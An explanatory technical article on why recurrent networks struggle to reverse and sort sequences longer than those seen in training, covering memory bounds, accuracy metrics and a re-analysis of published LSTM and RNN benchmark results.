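# Length generalisation of recurrent networks on sequence reversal and sorting

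## Recurrent networks, the two tasks, and how length generalisation is measured

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size vector called its state. The elements are tokens, such as words, letters or integers, and the set of distinct tokens is the vocabulary. Because the network applies the same weights at every step, it can run on a sequence of any length, though its answers may not be correct at every length. Length generalisation means correct performance on sequences longer than any in the training data. Researchers often test it with two simple tasks, reversing a sequence and sorting it. The rule for each task is the same at every length, so a network that has learned the rule should also succeed on longer sequences, while one that has fitted its training examples in some other way might not.

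### The recurrent update

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, write the step that defines a recurrent network as

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at step $t$, $h_t$ is the state after the network has read it, and $f$ is a function with learned weights. The state usually starts as a vector of zeros. In practice, a lookup table first replaces each token with a learned vector, its embedding $e_t$. To produce an output, another layer turns the state into one score per vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. The most probable token is the network's answer.

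The plainest choice of $f$ gives the simple RNN, which Wang (2023), in *Learning Transductions and Alignments with RNN Seq2seq Models*, writes as

$$h_t = \tanh(W[h_{t-1}; e_t] + b)$$

The square brackets join two vectors end to end, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. Training is hard because each step rewrites the whole state. It sends an error signal backwards from the output through every earlier step, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor. Over many steps, the product tends to shrink towards zero or grow very large, and the network then fails to learn the connection between an early token and a late output.

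The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, eases this problem with a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and with gates that control what enters and leaves it:

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i[h_{t-1}; e_t] + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f[h_{t-1}; e_t] + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o[h_{t-1}; e_t] + b_o)$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c[h_{t-1}; e_t] + b_c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

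The sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps every gate value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ (distinct from the update function $f$) sets how much of the old cell is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell passes into $h_t$. With a forget gate at 1 and an input gate at 0, a cell entry carries over to the next step unchanged. With a forget gate at 0.9, about 35% of the entry is left after ten steps. According to the tutorial *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023), the original LSTM of 1997 had only input and output gates, and Felix Gers and colleagues added the forget gate in 2000.

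Cho and colleagues introduced the gated recurrent unit (GRU) as a simpler alternative to the LSTM. It has no separate cell. One gate blends the old state with a new candidate state, and another controls how much of the old state is used to compute that candidate.

### Reversal and sorting

Morita (2024), in *Positional Encoding Helps Recurrent Neural Networks Handle a Large Vocabulary*, illustrates both tasks with the same four integers. Given 8, 29, 2, 11, a network that reverses should write 11, 2, 29, 8, and a network that sorts in ascending order should write 2, 8, 11, 29. Neither answer can begin before the input has ended, since the last token may be the one to write first. So the network reads to the end and only then starts to write:

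| Step | Network reads | Reversal: network writes | Sorting: network writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | | |
| 2 | 29 | | |
| 3 | 2 | | |
| 4 | 11 | | |
| 5 | blank | 11 | 2 |
| 6 | blank | 2 | 8 |
| 7 | blank | 29 | 11 |
| 8 | blank | 8 | 29 |

After step 4 the network receives no more input and can use only what is stored in its state. In reversal, the delay between reading a token and writing it depends only on the token's position. The delay is one step for the 11, three for the 2, five for the 29 and seven for the 8; in a sequence of length $n$, it is $2(n-t)+1$ steps for the token at position $t$. In sorting, the delay also depends on the values of all the tokens. The 8 comes out second here, but it would come out first if the 2 were a 20. As Wang puts it, no static alignment between input and output positions can solve the sorting task. Sorting does, however, allow the network to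 discard the order in which the tokens arrived, which it must keep for reversal.

Reversal and sorting are useful test tasks because a one-line program can compute the right answer at any length, and because the experimenter can vary length and vocabulary separately and generate as much data as needed. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) uses its own synthetic tasks for a similar reason: they isolate one computation from language understanding, dataset quirks and memorised text.

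### Two ways of writing the answer

In the table above, the network reads blanks while it answers. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) use this format in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*. They append as many blank tokens as the answer has tokens, so the binary string 011 is followed by three blanks, and the network should write 110 as it reads them. Morita replaces the blank with a "command", one learned vector that the network reads at every output step. In both versions, the first blank or command marks the end of the input and the answer stops after the last one, so the network doesn't have to determine where its answer ends. The network also never reads what it has written, so its state must keep track of how much of the answer it has written.

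The other format is the encoder-decoder, which Cho and colleagues, and independently Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, applied to machine translation. One recurrent network, the encoder, reads the input and hands its final state to a second, the decoder. The decoder first reads a start symbol, and from then on each of its inputs is the token it has just written. For the reversal of 8, 29, 2, 11 it reads the start symbol and writes 11, reads 11 and writes 2, and carries on until it reads 8 and writes an end symbol. Sutskever and colleagues express the probability of a whole answer $y_1, \ldots, y_m$ as a product over its tokens, where $v$ is the vector that the encoder passes on:

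$$p(y_1, \ldots, y_m \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid v, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

A decoder has some help that a blank-reading network lacks. In sorting, for instance, the last token it wrote is a lower bound on the next. But it also has to produce the end symbol at the right point, which for reversal and sorting means after exactly as many tokens as it read. Experimenters commonly train the decoder with teacher forcing, giving it the correct previous token instead of its own guess, and Wang does so. At test time a wrong token becomes the next input, which never happens under teacher forcing. Scores from the two formats are therefore not quite comparable, even for the same task at the same length.

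Many encoder-decoders also have attention. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that squeezing a sentence into one fixed-length vector was a bottleneck, and let the decoder search the input again at each output step. In Wang's version the network stores every encoder state $h_1, \ldots, h_n$. At each output step it computes a score $s_i$ for how well each stored state matches the current decoder state, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

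$$a_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s_j)}$$

The decoder then reads the weighted sum of the stored states along with its usual input. To reverse a sequence, the weight would have to be on the last input position at the first output step and move back one position at each later step. With attention, the network's memory grows with the input, whereas a recurrent network without attention has to fit everything into one state, so results with and without attention are evidence about different questions.

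### Three tests that are easy to confuse

A paper may report that an LSTM "can reverse sequences" on the strength of any of three quite different tests.

The easiest test to set up uses one length throughout. Morita's main experiments train networks on sequences of 64 integers and test them on new random sequences of the same length. In reversal, the token from step 64 is then always due at step 65 and the token from step 1 at step 128, so a network could pass with a solution that depends on those step numbers.

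When networks are trained and tested on the same range of lengths, they cannot rely on a fixed schedule for switching from reading to writing. In a further experiment, Morita varies the length between 32 and 64 in both training and testing, so at step 40 the network may still be reading or already be writing. Wang trains on strings of 6 to 15 letters, with 1,000 strings per length, and tests on 5,000 new strings at each of the same lengths. Memorising the training strings would not help, because there are about 309 million possible strings of six letters alone. Memorisation is harder to rule out when the vocabulary is small. Delétang and colleagues train on 128 million sequences of up to 40 tokens, or about 3.2 million per length, but only about a million binary strings of length 20 exist. Their training data therefore includes most of those strings and practically all of the shorter ones.

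Testing length generalisation in the strict sense requires sequences longer than any in training. Delétang and colleagues train on lengths 1 to 40 and test on 41 to 500. Wang's test on untrained lengths covers 1 to 5 as well as 16 to 30, so a network that got every short string right and every long one wrong would still score 25% overall. *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (2015) applies all three tests to sorting, with arrays of exactly 20 digits, arrays of varying length up to 20, and longer arrays.

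| Experiment | Vocabulary | State size | Trained lengths | Tested lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morita, one length | up to 16,384 | 512 | 64 | 64 |
| Morita, varied length | 16,384 | 512 | 32–64 | 32–64 |
| Wang | 26 | 512 | 6–15 | 6–15, then 1–5 and 16–30 |
| Delétang and colleagues | 2 for reversal, 5 for sorting | 256 | 1–40 | 41–500 |

Classical learning theory covers only tests at the trained lengths, because it assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. More examples of those lengths reduce the test error there but need not help at longer lengths. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) finds that for Transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models, the length of the training sequences determines which behaviours of the target function can appear in them, and the number of sequences determines how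 reliably the network learns those behaviours. Training on a range of lengths may matter too. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports no length generalisation on a counting task after training at a single length. A single length can be enough, though, since the network in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026), which trains on every intermediate step of the algorithm, sees only length 16 in training and generalises to lengths 64 and 128.

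### Token accuracy, full-sequence accuracy and chance

Token accuracy is the share of output tokens that are correct, and full-sequence accuracy is the share of outputs in which every token is correct. If a network reverses 8, 29, 2, 11 as 11, 2, 29, 9, its token accuracy is 75%, but the output counts as wrong for full-sequence accuracy. Delétang and colleagues use the misleading name "per-sequence accuracy" for the percentage of correct tokens within each sequence, which is token accuracy. Morita also reports token accuracy, while Wang relies mainly on full-sequence accuracy and counts the end symbol as part of the answer.

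Token accuracy is hard to interpret without the chance level. With $K$ equally likely tokens, random guessing gets $1/K$ of them right, which is 50% for binary strings, 20% for a vocabulary of five, and about 4% for Wang's 26 letters. A network that retains some tokens and guesses the rest could score 60% on binary reversal by retaining only 20% of them. With a vocabulary of thousands, the same score would require retaining nearly 60%. For full-sequence accuracy, the chance level is negligible. At length 41, random guessing would correctly reverse fewer than one binary string in a trillion.

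For sorting, $1/K$ is too low a baseline. Delétang and colleagues give 20% as the chance level for their five-token sorting task, but a program that counts only the length of the input can score much higher. It fills the first fifth of its answer with the lowest value, the next fifth with the second lowest, and so on. If the inputs are uniformly random, each value makes up roughly a fifth of a long sequence, so the program makes errors only near the boundaries between values. Its expected token accuracy is about $1 - 1.42/\sqrt{n}$, or 78% at length 41 and 94% at length 500. Averaged over lengths 41 to 500, it scores about 90%, the threshold at which Delétang and colleagues consider a network to have generalised. A sorting score on this benchmark must therefore be well above 90% to be evidence that the network counted anything other than the length.

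Averaging over lengths can also hide a partial success. Suppose a network reverses binary strings perfectly up to length 80, twice the longest trained length, and guesses beyond that. Its average accuracy over lengths 41 to 500 would be 54%, close to the 50% of a network that guesses from length 41 onwards. Curves of accuracy against length are more informative than averages when papers include them.

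### How errors compound

A high token accuracy can go with a low full-sequence accuracy. If each token has probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, and errors are independent of one another, an answer of $n$ tokens is entirely correct with probability

$$P(\text{all correct}) = (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

Wang uses this formula to explain why long outputs are hard for any network that writes token by token. At 99% per token, about 74% of answers are perfect at length 30, and under 1% at length 500:

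| Token accuracy | Length 15 | Length 30 | Length 100 | Length 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 86.0% | 74.0% | 36.6% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 98.5% | 97.0% | 90.5% | 60.6% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 95.1% |

The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every position and that one error doesn't change the chance of another. Real errors tend to cluster. A network might get 99% of sequences perfectly right and the remaining 1% badly wrong, and its full-sequence accuracy would then be 99% at any length. Without the independence assumption, a token accuracy of 99% at length 30 is compatible with anything from 70% to 99% of sequences being fully correct. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for a related task, in which a Transformer that reapplies the same layers follows five objects through a series of swaps.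 On 20 to 40 swaps, the strongest model listed places 66.1% of the objects correctly. If errors were independent, 12.6% of the answers would be fully correct, but the actual figure is 35.1%.

The assumption that $\varepsilon$ is constant matters more for length generalisation. If a network applied the right rule with a little numerical noise, its full-sequence accuracy would fall roughly as the table shows, while its token accuracy would stay level. If token accuracy also falls as sequences get longer, compounding errors cannot fully explain the loss of full-sequence accuracy.

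### Best runs and average runs

Training starts from random weights, and the random seed that sets them can decide whether a network generalises. Delétang and colleagues train each network from ten seeds at three learning rates and report the best score because, they argue, the maximum better indicates whether an architecture can learn the right algorithm at all. Their LSTM scores 99.3% on sorting in its best run but averages 79.4% over seeds, with a standard deviation of 21.9 points. Wang reports the best of three runs in the main results and the averages in an appendix. In both cases, the best run was chosen by its score on the same lengths used for the reported results, so the best-run scores are biased upwards as estimates of how a new run would perform. Morita reports averages over five seeds with confidence intervals, and Jung and colleagues report means over three.

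## How much an exact reversal or sort must remember

After reading the input, a recurrent network without attention has to produce its output from its state alone. The number of states it can be in at that point therefore limits what it can reverse or sort, however well it is trained. By the pigeonhole principle, if there are more inputs than states, at least two inputs must share a state.

### Counting the states

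Once a network has read its last input token, its state determines the whole answer. In the blank-reading format, this is because every later input is the same blank. A decoder also reads the tokens it has written, but its first token depends only on the state it received, and each later token depends only on that state and the tokens already written. Two inputs that lead to the same state therefore get the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them if their correct answers differ. An exact network thus needs at least one state for every distinct correct answer.

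In reversal, every input has its own answer. There are $K^n$ sequences of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $K$, so the state must hold at least

$$\log_2 K^n = n \log_2 K \text{ bits}$$

In sorting, all inputs that contain the same tokens in a different order share an answer. The network needs only the count of each kind of token, and there are $\binom{n+K-1}{K-1}$ ways to divide $n$ tokens among $K$ kinds, so the requirement is

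$$\log_2 \binom{n+K-1}{K-1} \text{ bits}$$

With three binary tokens, for example, reversal has eight possible answers and sorting has four (000, 001, 011 and 111), which makes 3 bits against 2. The difference is much larger at the lengths that experimenters use:

| Vocabulary | Length | Bits to reverse | Bits to sort | Sorting as a share of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 5 | 13% |
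| 2 | 500 | 500 | 9 | 2% |
| 5 | 500 | 1,161 | 31 | 3% |
| 26 | 15 | 71 | 35 | 50% |
| 26 | 30 | 141 | 51 | 36% |
| 16,384 | 64 | 896 | 600 | 67% |

For a fixed vocabulary, the memory needed for reversal grows in proportion to length, while the memory needed for sorting grows with the logarithm of length. Going from 250 to 500 tokens adds 250 bits when reversing a binary string but only about 4 bits when sorting five kinds of token. The 31 bits in the table cover every possible input, including lopsided ones such as 500 copies of one token, but the counts in uniformly random sequences carry only about 20 bits of information on average.

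The gap narrows when the vocabulary is large relative to the length. If all $n$ tokens are different, $n!$ orderings share one sorted answer, so sorting saves $\log_2 n!$ bits compared with reversal, which is the most it can save. At length 64 this maximum is 296 bits, whatever the vocabulary, while the memory needed for reversal keeps rising with $\log_2 K$. With Morita's largest vocabulary, 16,384 integers, sorting needs two thirds as much memory as reversal.

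A network whose state is even a few bits too small cannot reverse most strings exactly. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this for copying, and the same bound holds for reversal because it has as many possible answers. If the state can take $|S|$ values, the network gets at most a share $|S|/K^n$ of uniformly random strings entirely right, so a network that is ten bits short can reverse at most one string in 1,024. The bound applies only to full-sequence accuracy.

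### State complexity and the matching automata

The same count can be made for networks. Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, defines state complexity as the number of values a network's state can take after inputs of length $n$. Merrill multiplies all the weights by a number and lets that number grow without limit, so that tiny differences between activations don't make the count unmanageable. Every gate then ends up at 0 or 1 and every tanh at −1 or 1. Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, call the result a saturated network and measure its memory in bits.

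However long the input, a saturated simple RNN with $k$ units has at most $2^k$ states, and a saturated GRU has at most $3^k$. In a saturated LSTM, each entry of the cell state can rise or fall by 1 at every step, so after $n$ steps it can have any whole-number value from $-n$ to $n$. With $k$ entries, the cell state has up to $(2n+1)^k$ values, so its memory in bits grows with the logarithm of $n$. Attention stores an encoder state for each input position, so its memory grows in proportion to $n$.

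| Memory as length grows | Network | Matching automaton | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | saturated simple RNN, GRU | finite-state automaton | parity |
| logarithmic | saturated LSTM | counter machine | sorting a fixed vocabulary |
| proportional to length | network with attention or a stack | automaton with a stack | reversal |

The parity task is to decide whether a binary string contains an even number of 1s. A machine with two states can solve it at any length by switching state at every 1. Sorting tokens from a fixed vocabulary takes one counter for each kind of token, and an LSTM can use entries of its cell state as counters. Reversal takes a stack, a memory that returns the last token stored first. The machine pushes each token onto the stack as it reads and pops them as it writes.

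Counters can't replace the stack. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, prove this for palindromes with a marked midpoint, where a machine must remember the first half to check the second. A machine with $|Q|$ internal states and $k$ counters can reach at most $|Q|(2n+1)^k$ configurations after $n$ tokens. Once $n$ is large enough, this is always fewer than the $2^n$ possible binary first halves of length $n$, so the machine can't distinguish them all. With one state and five counters, this is true from $n = 30$ onwards.

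Sorting requires far fewer bits of memory than reversal, but Delétang and colleagues place it higher. They rank tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which orders formal languages by the kind of machine needed to process them. Reversal is context-free, while sorting five kinds of token is context-sensitive, which is the higher level. The hierarchy ranks how a machine may access its memory, and is a poor guide to how much memory it needs.

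### Turing-completeness and finite precision

These limits seem to contradict a famous result, that recurrent networks are Turing-complete and so can carry out any computation a program can. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved it with a construction in which 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine. Its central device stores a whole binary stack in the value $q$ of one unit, as a fraction in base 4:

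$$\text{push } 0:\ q \to \tfrac{q}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4} \qquad \text{push } 1:\ q \to \tfrac{q}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4} \qquad \text{pop } I:\ q \to 4q - 2I - 1$$

Here $I$ is the token on top of the stack, and an empty stack has $q = 0$. If the top token is 0, $q$ lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and if it is 1, $q$ is at least 0.75. The gap between those ranges lets another unit read the top token reliably. Pushing 0, 1, 1 takes $q$ from 0 to 0.25, then 0.8125, then 0.953125, so $q$ alone stores the whole string. Popping takes $q$ back through 0.8125 and 0.25 to 0 and returns the tokens in reverse order, as 1, 1, 0.

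However, every push adds two binary digits to $q$, so a string of 500 tokens needs a number with 1,000 binary digits. Weiss and colleagues estimate that a 32-bit number has room for roughly 15 pushes. Each pop also multiplies any rounding error by four, so an error of one part in ten million grows to about a tenth after ten pops.

The proof also assumes unlimited time. Its network can keep running after the input ends and takes about four steps for each step of the machine it simulates, while the networks in the reversal and sorting experiments get one step per output token. That is enough time to reverse a sequence with a stack, so the obstacle for reversal is precision. A sorting program that makes repeated passes over the data would need more steps.

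RNNs have this power only under both assumptions. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple RNNs with finite precision recognise exactly the languages that finite-state automata recognise. This restriction concerns inputs of unlimited length, and it excludes very little at length 500. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) proves that a finite-state machine needs at least $K^T$ states to copy strings of length $T$ over $K$ symbols. Binary strings of length 500 therefore require at least $2^{500}$ states, and 256 numbers of 32 bits each have $2^{8192}$ possible settings, well above that minimum.

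### Is memory what runs out?

Measured this way, the networks in the experiments have far more memory than they need. A state of 512 numbers at 32 bits each nominally holds 16,384 bits. Morita's hardest reversals need 896 bits, and Wang's longest strings, at 30 letters, need 141. The networks of Delétang and colleagues have 256 units, or 8,192 bits, for binary strings that need at most 500. An LSTM of the same size holds twice as many bits because it also carries a cell state.

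Yet the best LSTM of Delétang and colleagues scores only 60.9% on reversal at lengths 41 to 500, where guessing gets 50%. A network that always retained 40 tokens, the longest trained length, and guessed the rest would average the same score. So would one that reversed perfectly up to length 140 and guessed on longer sequences. Neither would use more than 2% of its nominal memory. Their simple RNN fails at sorting, which requires even less memory, never more than 31 bits. Its best score on that task is 27.9%.

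The place where failure begins is also wrong for a memory limit. Jelassi and colleagues trained an LSTM to copy strings of up to 50 letters until it was perfect at those lengths. On longer strings, its full-sequence accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, although one more letter requires only 4.7 more bits. A memory limit depends on the size of the state, and it would be a strange coincidence if it lay just past the longest trained length. (In a separate experiment, their LSTM could not learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters at all. Too little usable memory might explain that result, and so might difficulty in training.)

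Merrill removed the memory limit by adding attention, which gave the network access to every token it had read. He trained an LSTM encoder-decoder with 10 hidden units to reverse 800 binary strings of about 10 tokens, then tested it on strings of about 50. Without attention, the network scored 94.0% on new short strings and 51.6% on the long ones. With attention, it scored 100% on the short strings but 51.7% on the long ones, still no better than chance.

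### Why usable memory is smaller

A network may not be able to use all its nominal bits. Two states count as different memories only if later steps keep them distinct and the output layer can distinguish them. If a unit's values run from −1 to 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 means that stored values must be 0.1 apart to be safe, the unit has 21 usable values. That is about 4.4 bits instead of 32, so 512 such units would hold about 2,250 bits. With ten times the noise and spacing, each unit has three usable values and the total is about 810 bits, less than Morita's hardest reversals require.

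Merrill also tested how noise affects trained networks on a task that requires counting to 2,000 or more with only two hidden units. Without noise, the simple RNN, the GRU and the LSTM all solved it. When Merrill added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the state at every step, accuracy fell to 49.9% for the simple RNN and 53.9% for the GRU, but stayed at 99.9% for the LSTM. An LSTM cell can grow without bound, so successive counts can differ by 1. A single unit confined between −1 and 1 would have to space 2,000 counts about 0.001 apart.

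Estimates from trained networks vary with the measure. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that all common recurrent architectures can store about one real number from their input per hidden unit, and concluded that memory for the input does not limit them in practice. But they measured storage of a single input vector, which is easier than keeping hundreds of tokens in order. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) tested recall of paired tokens in linear attention, a recurrent layer whose state is a matrix. With a vocabulary of 8,192, a state of $S$ numbers could retrieve about $S/32$ pairs. Counting only the retrieved token, which carries at most 13 bits, this is about 0.4 bits per number in the state. At the same rate, 256 units would hold roughly 100 bits, too few to reverse a binary string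 of 500 tokens but more than enough for one of 41. The rate may not carry over to LSTMs, since *Naju* (2026) finds that retention depends on the rules for updating and gating the state as well as on the state's size.

Storing more in each unit also makes the storage less safe. Near −1 and 1 the tanh function is almost flat, so small errors shrink from one step to the next, but a unit used this way holds only one bit. This works well when a task needs few states. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) trained networks on finite-state tasks with strings of at most 100 characters, and their states stayed in separate clusters over strings of a million characters. A simple RNN with 256 units could store at most 256 binary tokens this way, so it would run out of safe storage within the range that Delétang and colleagues tested. That would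 still be too late to account for their result, because a simple RNN that reversed perfectly up to length 256 and guessed from there on would average 73%, and their best one scores 62.0%.

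## How trained recurrent networks reverse sequences

Recurrent networks can learn to reverse new sequences almost perfectly at the lengths in their training data, but they get few answers entirely right at other lengths, even though their states nominally have more than enough capacity. Many of the wrong answers are partly correct, and the correct parts give some indication of what the networks learned.

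### Reversal and copying at the trained lengths

Wang compared simple RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs on four tasks, including reversal and plain copying. All were encoder-decoders with one layer on each side, and Wang trained each type with and without attention. Training ran for up to 500 passes through the training strings (epochs), and stopped early if the network got nearly everything right on both those strings and a separate validation set. The table gives full-sequence accuracy on new strings, from the best of three runs:

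| Network | Reversal, 6–15 letters | Reversal, other lengths | Copying, 6–15 letters | Copying, other lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 99.55% | 23.89% | 42.82% | 0.00% |
| GRU | 88.46% | 19.72% | 70.46% | 10.41% |
| LSTM | 92.85% | 12.42% | 77.57% | 10.01% |
| Simple RNN with attention | 99.98% | 40.14% | 99.97% | 25.52% |
| GRU with attention | 99.87% | 23.54% | 100.00% | 37.41% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.88% | 25.79% | 100.00% | 36.37% |

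All six networks reversed all their training strings correctly. The gated networks without attention did less well on new strings of the same lengths, where the LSTM got 92.85% right. It got 98.92% of tokens right, so its wrong answers had, on average, about 15% of their tokens wrong. Without attention, accuracy also tended to fall as strings got longer within the trained range. Attention brought all three network types above 99.8% accuracy and made training much faster. The LSTM needed 90 epochs on average with attention and used all 500 without it.

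Copying was harder than reversal for every network without attention. The simple RNN correctly copied only 69.74% of the strings it had trained on. Both tasks require the same number of bits of memory, so the amount of memory cannot explain the difference.

Wang's explanation is based on the delay between reading a letter and writing it. A network that copies ten letters writes each one ten steps after reading it. In reversal, the delays are 1, 3, 5 and so on, up to 19 steps. The average is ten steps in both tasks, but half the delays in reversal are shorter. Error signals fade or blow up as they travel back through many steps, so short delays are the easiest to learn. A network learning reversal can therefore start with the last letters of the input and work towards the earlier ones, while copying has no short delays to start from. Sutskever and colleagues had made a similar argument about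 translation.

Formal language theory predicts the same ranking. A string followed by its reversal belongs to a context-free language, while a string followed by its copy belongs to a context-sensitive one, which is a level higher in the Chomsky hierarchy. We can't tell from these results alone which of the two explanations is right, but the one about delays also accounts for the effect of attention. With attention, the decoder can reach every stored state directly, so long delays matter less, and the gap between the two tasks disappears at the trained lengths. However, when Wang reduced the networks with attention to 16 units, the simple RNN and the LSTM learned copying better than reversal, for reasons Wang could not identify.

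Wang also trained recurrent networks with four hidden units to copy strings by writing each letter immediately after reading it. This task requires almost no memory, so it separates the difficulty of running for many steps from the difficulty of remembering. The networks had between 244 and 352 parameters, and all of them copied 10,000 strings of 10,000 letters without an error. Applying the same weights thousands of times therefore does not in itself prevent length generalisation. A network cannot reverse a string this way, because the first letter of the output is the last letter of the input.

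### Why the simple RNN did best

The simple RNN, which has no gates, reversed new strings better than the GRU and LSTM, both at the trained lengths and outside them, with and without attention. This is surprising because gates were supposed to make long delays easier to learn. In Wang's tests with attention and at least 32 hidden units, the worst simple RNN run beat the best GRU and LSTM runs at untrained lengths.

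Wang does not suggest a cause. One possible cause is network size. The simple RNN without attention has 1.2 million parameters and the LSTM has 3.2 million, and a smaller network might have less capacity to fit the training strings in an irregular way. However, Wang found that accuracy at untrained lengths did not rise or fall steadily with the number of parameters.

The simple RNN's update may also suit reversal. A simple RNN transforms its whole state in the same way at every step, so the decoder could reverse a string by undoing the encoder's transformations one at a time, recovering the most recent letter first. Siegelmann and Sontag's stack is an idealised case in which each push divides a number by four and each pop multiplies it by four. Such a network would not have to count the letters, because Wang's encoder reads a start symbol before the first letter, and a decoder working backwards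 through its memory would reach that symbol exactly when the answer is complete. This would fit with Wang's finding that simple RNNs fail when they do have to count. On a task that requires writing a string as many times as it has letters, the simple RNN with attention got only 1.99% of answers right at the trained lengths. But nobody has examined the states of Wang's reversal networks to see whether they work this way.

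The simple RNN also has a small advantage on the benchmark of Delétang and colleagues, which uses binary strings and a different training procedure. The advantage is therefore less likely to be an artifact of Wang's setup.

### Shorter and longer strings

A quarter of the test strings are shorter than any in training, so the scores outside the trained lengths don't measure only extrapolation to longer strings. Some of these short tests provide little information because only 26 one-letter strings and 676 two-letter strings exist, and Wang repeated them to reach 5,000 at each length.

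Still, the LSTM without attention scored only 12.42% overall. Even if all its correct answers were on the short strings, those with 1 to 5 letters, it reversed only about half of them, though it reversed 93% of new strings with 6 to 15 letters, the lengths it was trained on. Short strings need less memory and shorter delays than the training strings, so neither memory nor delay can explain these failures. What the LSTM learned was tied to the trained lengths, and did not carry over reliably to shorter strings or longer ones.

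The simple RNN with attention scored 40.14% on reversal. Short strings can contribute at most 25 points of that, so it must have reversed at least 20% of the strings with more than 15 letters. No other network's reversal score is high enough to prove more than slight extrapolation. The LSTM with attention could have reached its 25.79% by reversing only 1% of the longer strings correctly. Wang's results for individual lengths show that accuracy mostly declines with distance from the nearest trained length, so the successes are concentrated near the edges of the trained range.

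Token accuracy adds something that full-sequence accuracy hides. From Wang's two scores one can calculate how many tokens were right in the answers that were not fully correct:

| Network | Answers fully correct, untrained lengths | Tokens correct | Tokens correct within wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 23.89% | 72.77% | 64% |
| GRU | 19.72% | 53.57% | 42% |
| LSTM | 12.42% | 61.99% | 57% |
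| Simple RNN with attention | 40.14% | 69.36% | 49% |
| GRU with attention | 23.54% | 39.65% | 21% |
| LSTM with attention | 25.79% | 41.95% | 22% |

Guessing would get about 4% of tokens right, so even the failed answers contain a good deal of the input. A network that reversed all short strings correctly, but got only the first 15 letters of the answer right on longer strings, would get 25% of answers and about 73% of tokens right. The simple RNN without attention got 23.89% and 72.77%. This match doesn't prove that the RNN fails in the same way, since other mixtures of errors could produce the same two numbers.

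There is good reason to expect this kind of partial success in reversal, however, because the delay for a token depends only on its distance from the end of the input. In a string of 30 letters, the last 15 have the same delays as they would in a string of 15, and only the earlier letters have delays that never occurred in training. If the earlier letters do not disturb the state too much, the network can write the first half of the answer as it did in training. The second half depends on keeping letters after 15 or more others have arrived, which training never required.

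### Binary strings of up to 500 tokens

Delétang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 40 tokens and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Despite a million training steps, each with 128 new strings, their best LSTM scored only 60.9% on the longer strings and their best simple RNN 62.0%. A simple RNN with an added stack scored 100%, which shows that strings of up to 40 tokens contain enough information to learn the rule.

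Limited recall could account for these scores too. The earlier comparison with a network that recalls 40 tokens and guesses the rest rests on a calculation that is not in the paper. On a string of length $n$, the expected token accuracy of such a network is

$$\frac{40 + \frac{1}{2}(n-40)}{n} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{20}{n}$$

At length 50 this is 90%, at length 100 it is 70%, and at length 500 it is 54%. The average over all the tested lengths is

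$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{20}{460}\sum_{n=41}^{500}\frac{1}{n} \approx 0.609$$

This is within a tenth of a point of the LSTM's best score. Each recalled token adds about 0.27 points to the average, so any score on this test corresponds to a number of recalled tokens.

The same network would have to guess one token at length 41 and ten at length 50, so its full-sequence accuracy would fall from 50% to 0.1% between those lengths, while its token accuracy would still be 90% at length 50. A sudden collapse in full-sequence accuracy just past the trained range, such as Jelassi and colleagues found for copying, can therefore accompany a gradual decline in how much the network recalls.

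He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, describe a system where the cause of such a decline is known. Its controller stores each token in an external memory that reuses its addresses after $L$ steps. When a string is longer than $L$, the first $L$ tokens of the reversed answer are correct, and each later token is read from the wrong address and is correct half the time. The formula above, with $L$ in place of 40, gives the expected accuracy, and the measured accuracies differed from it by 0.27 percentage points on average.

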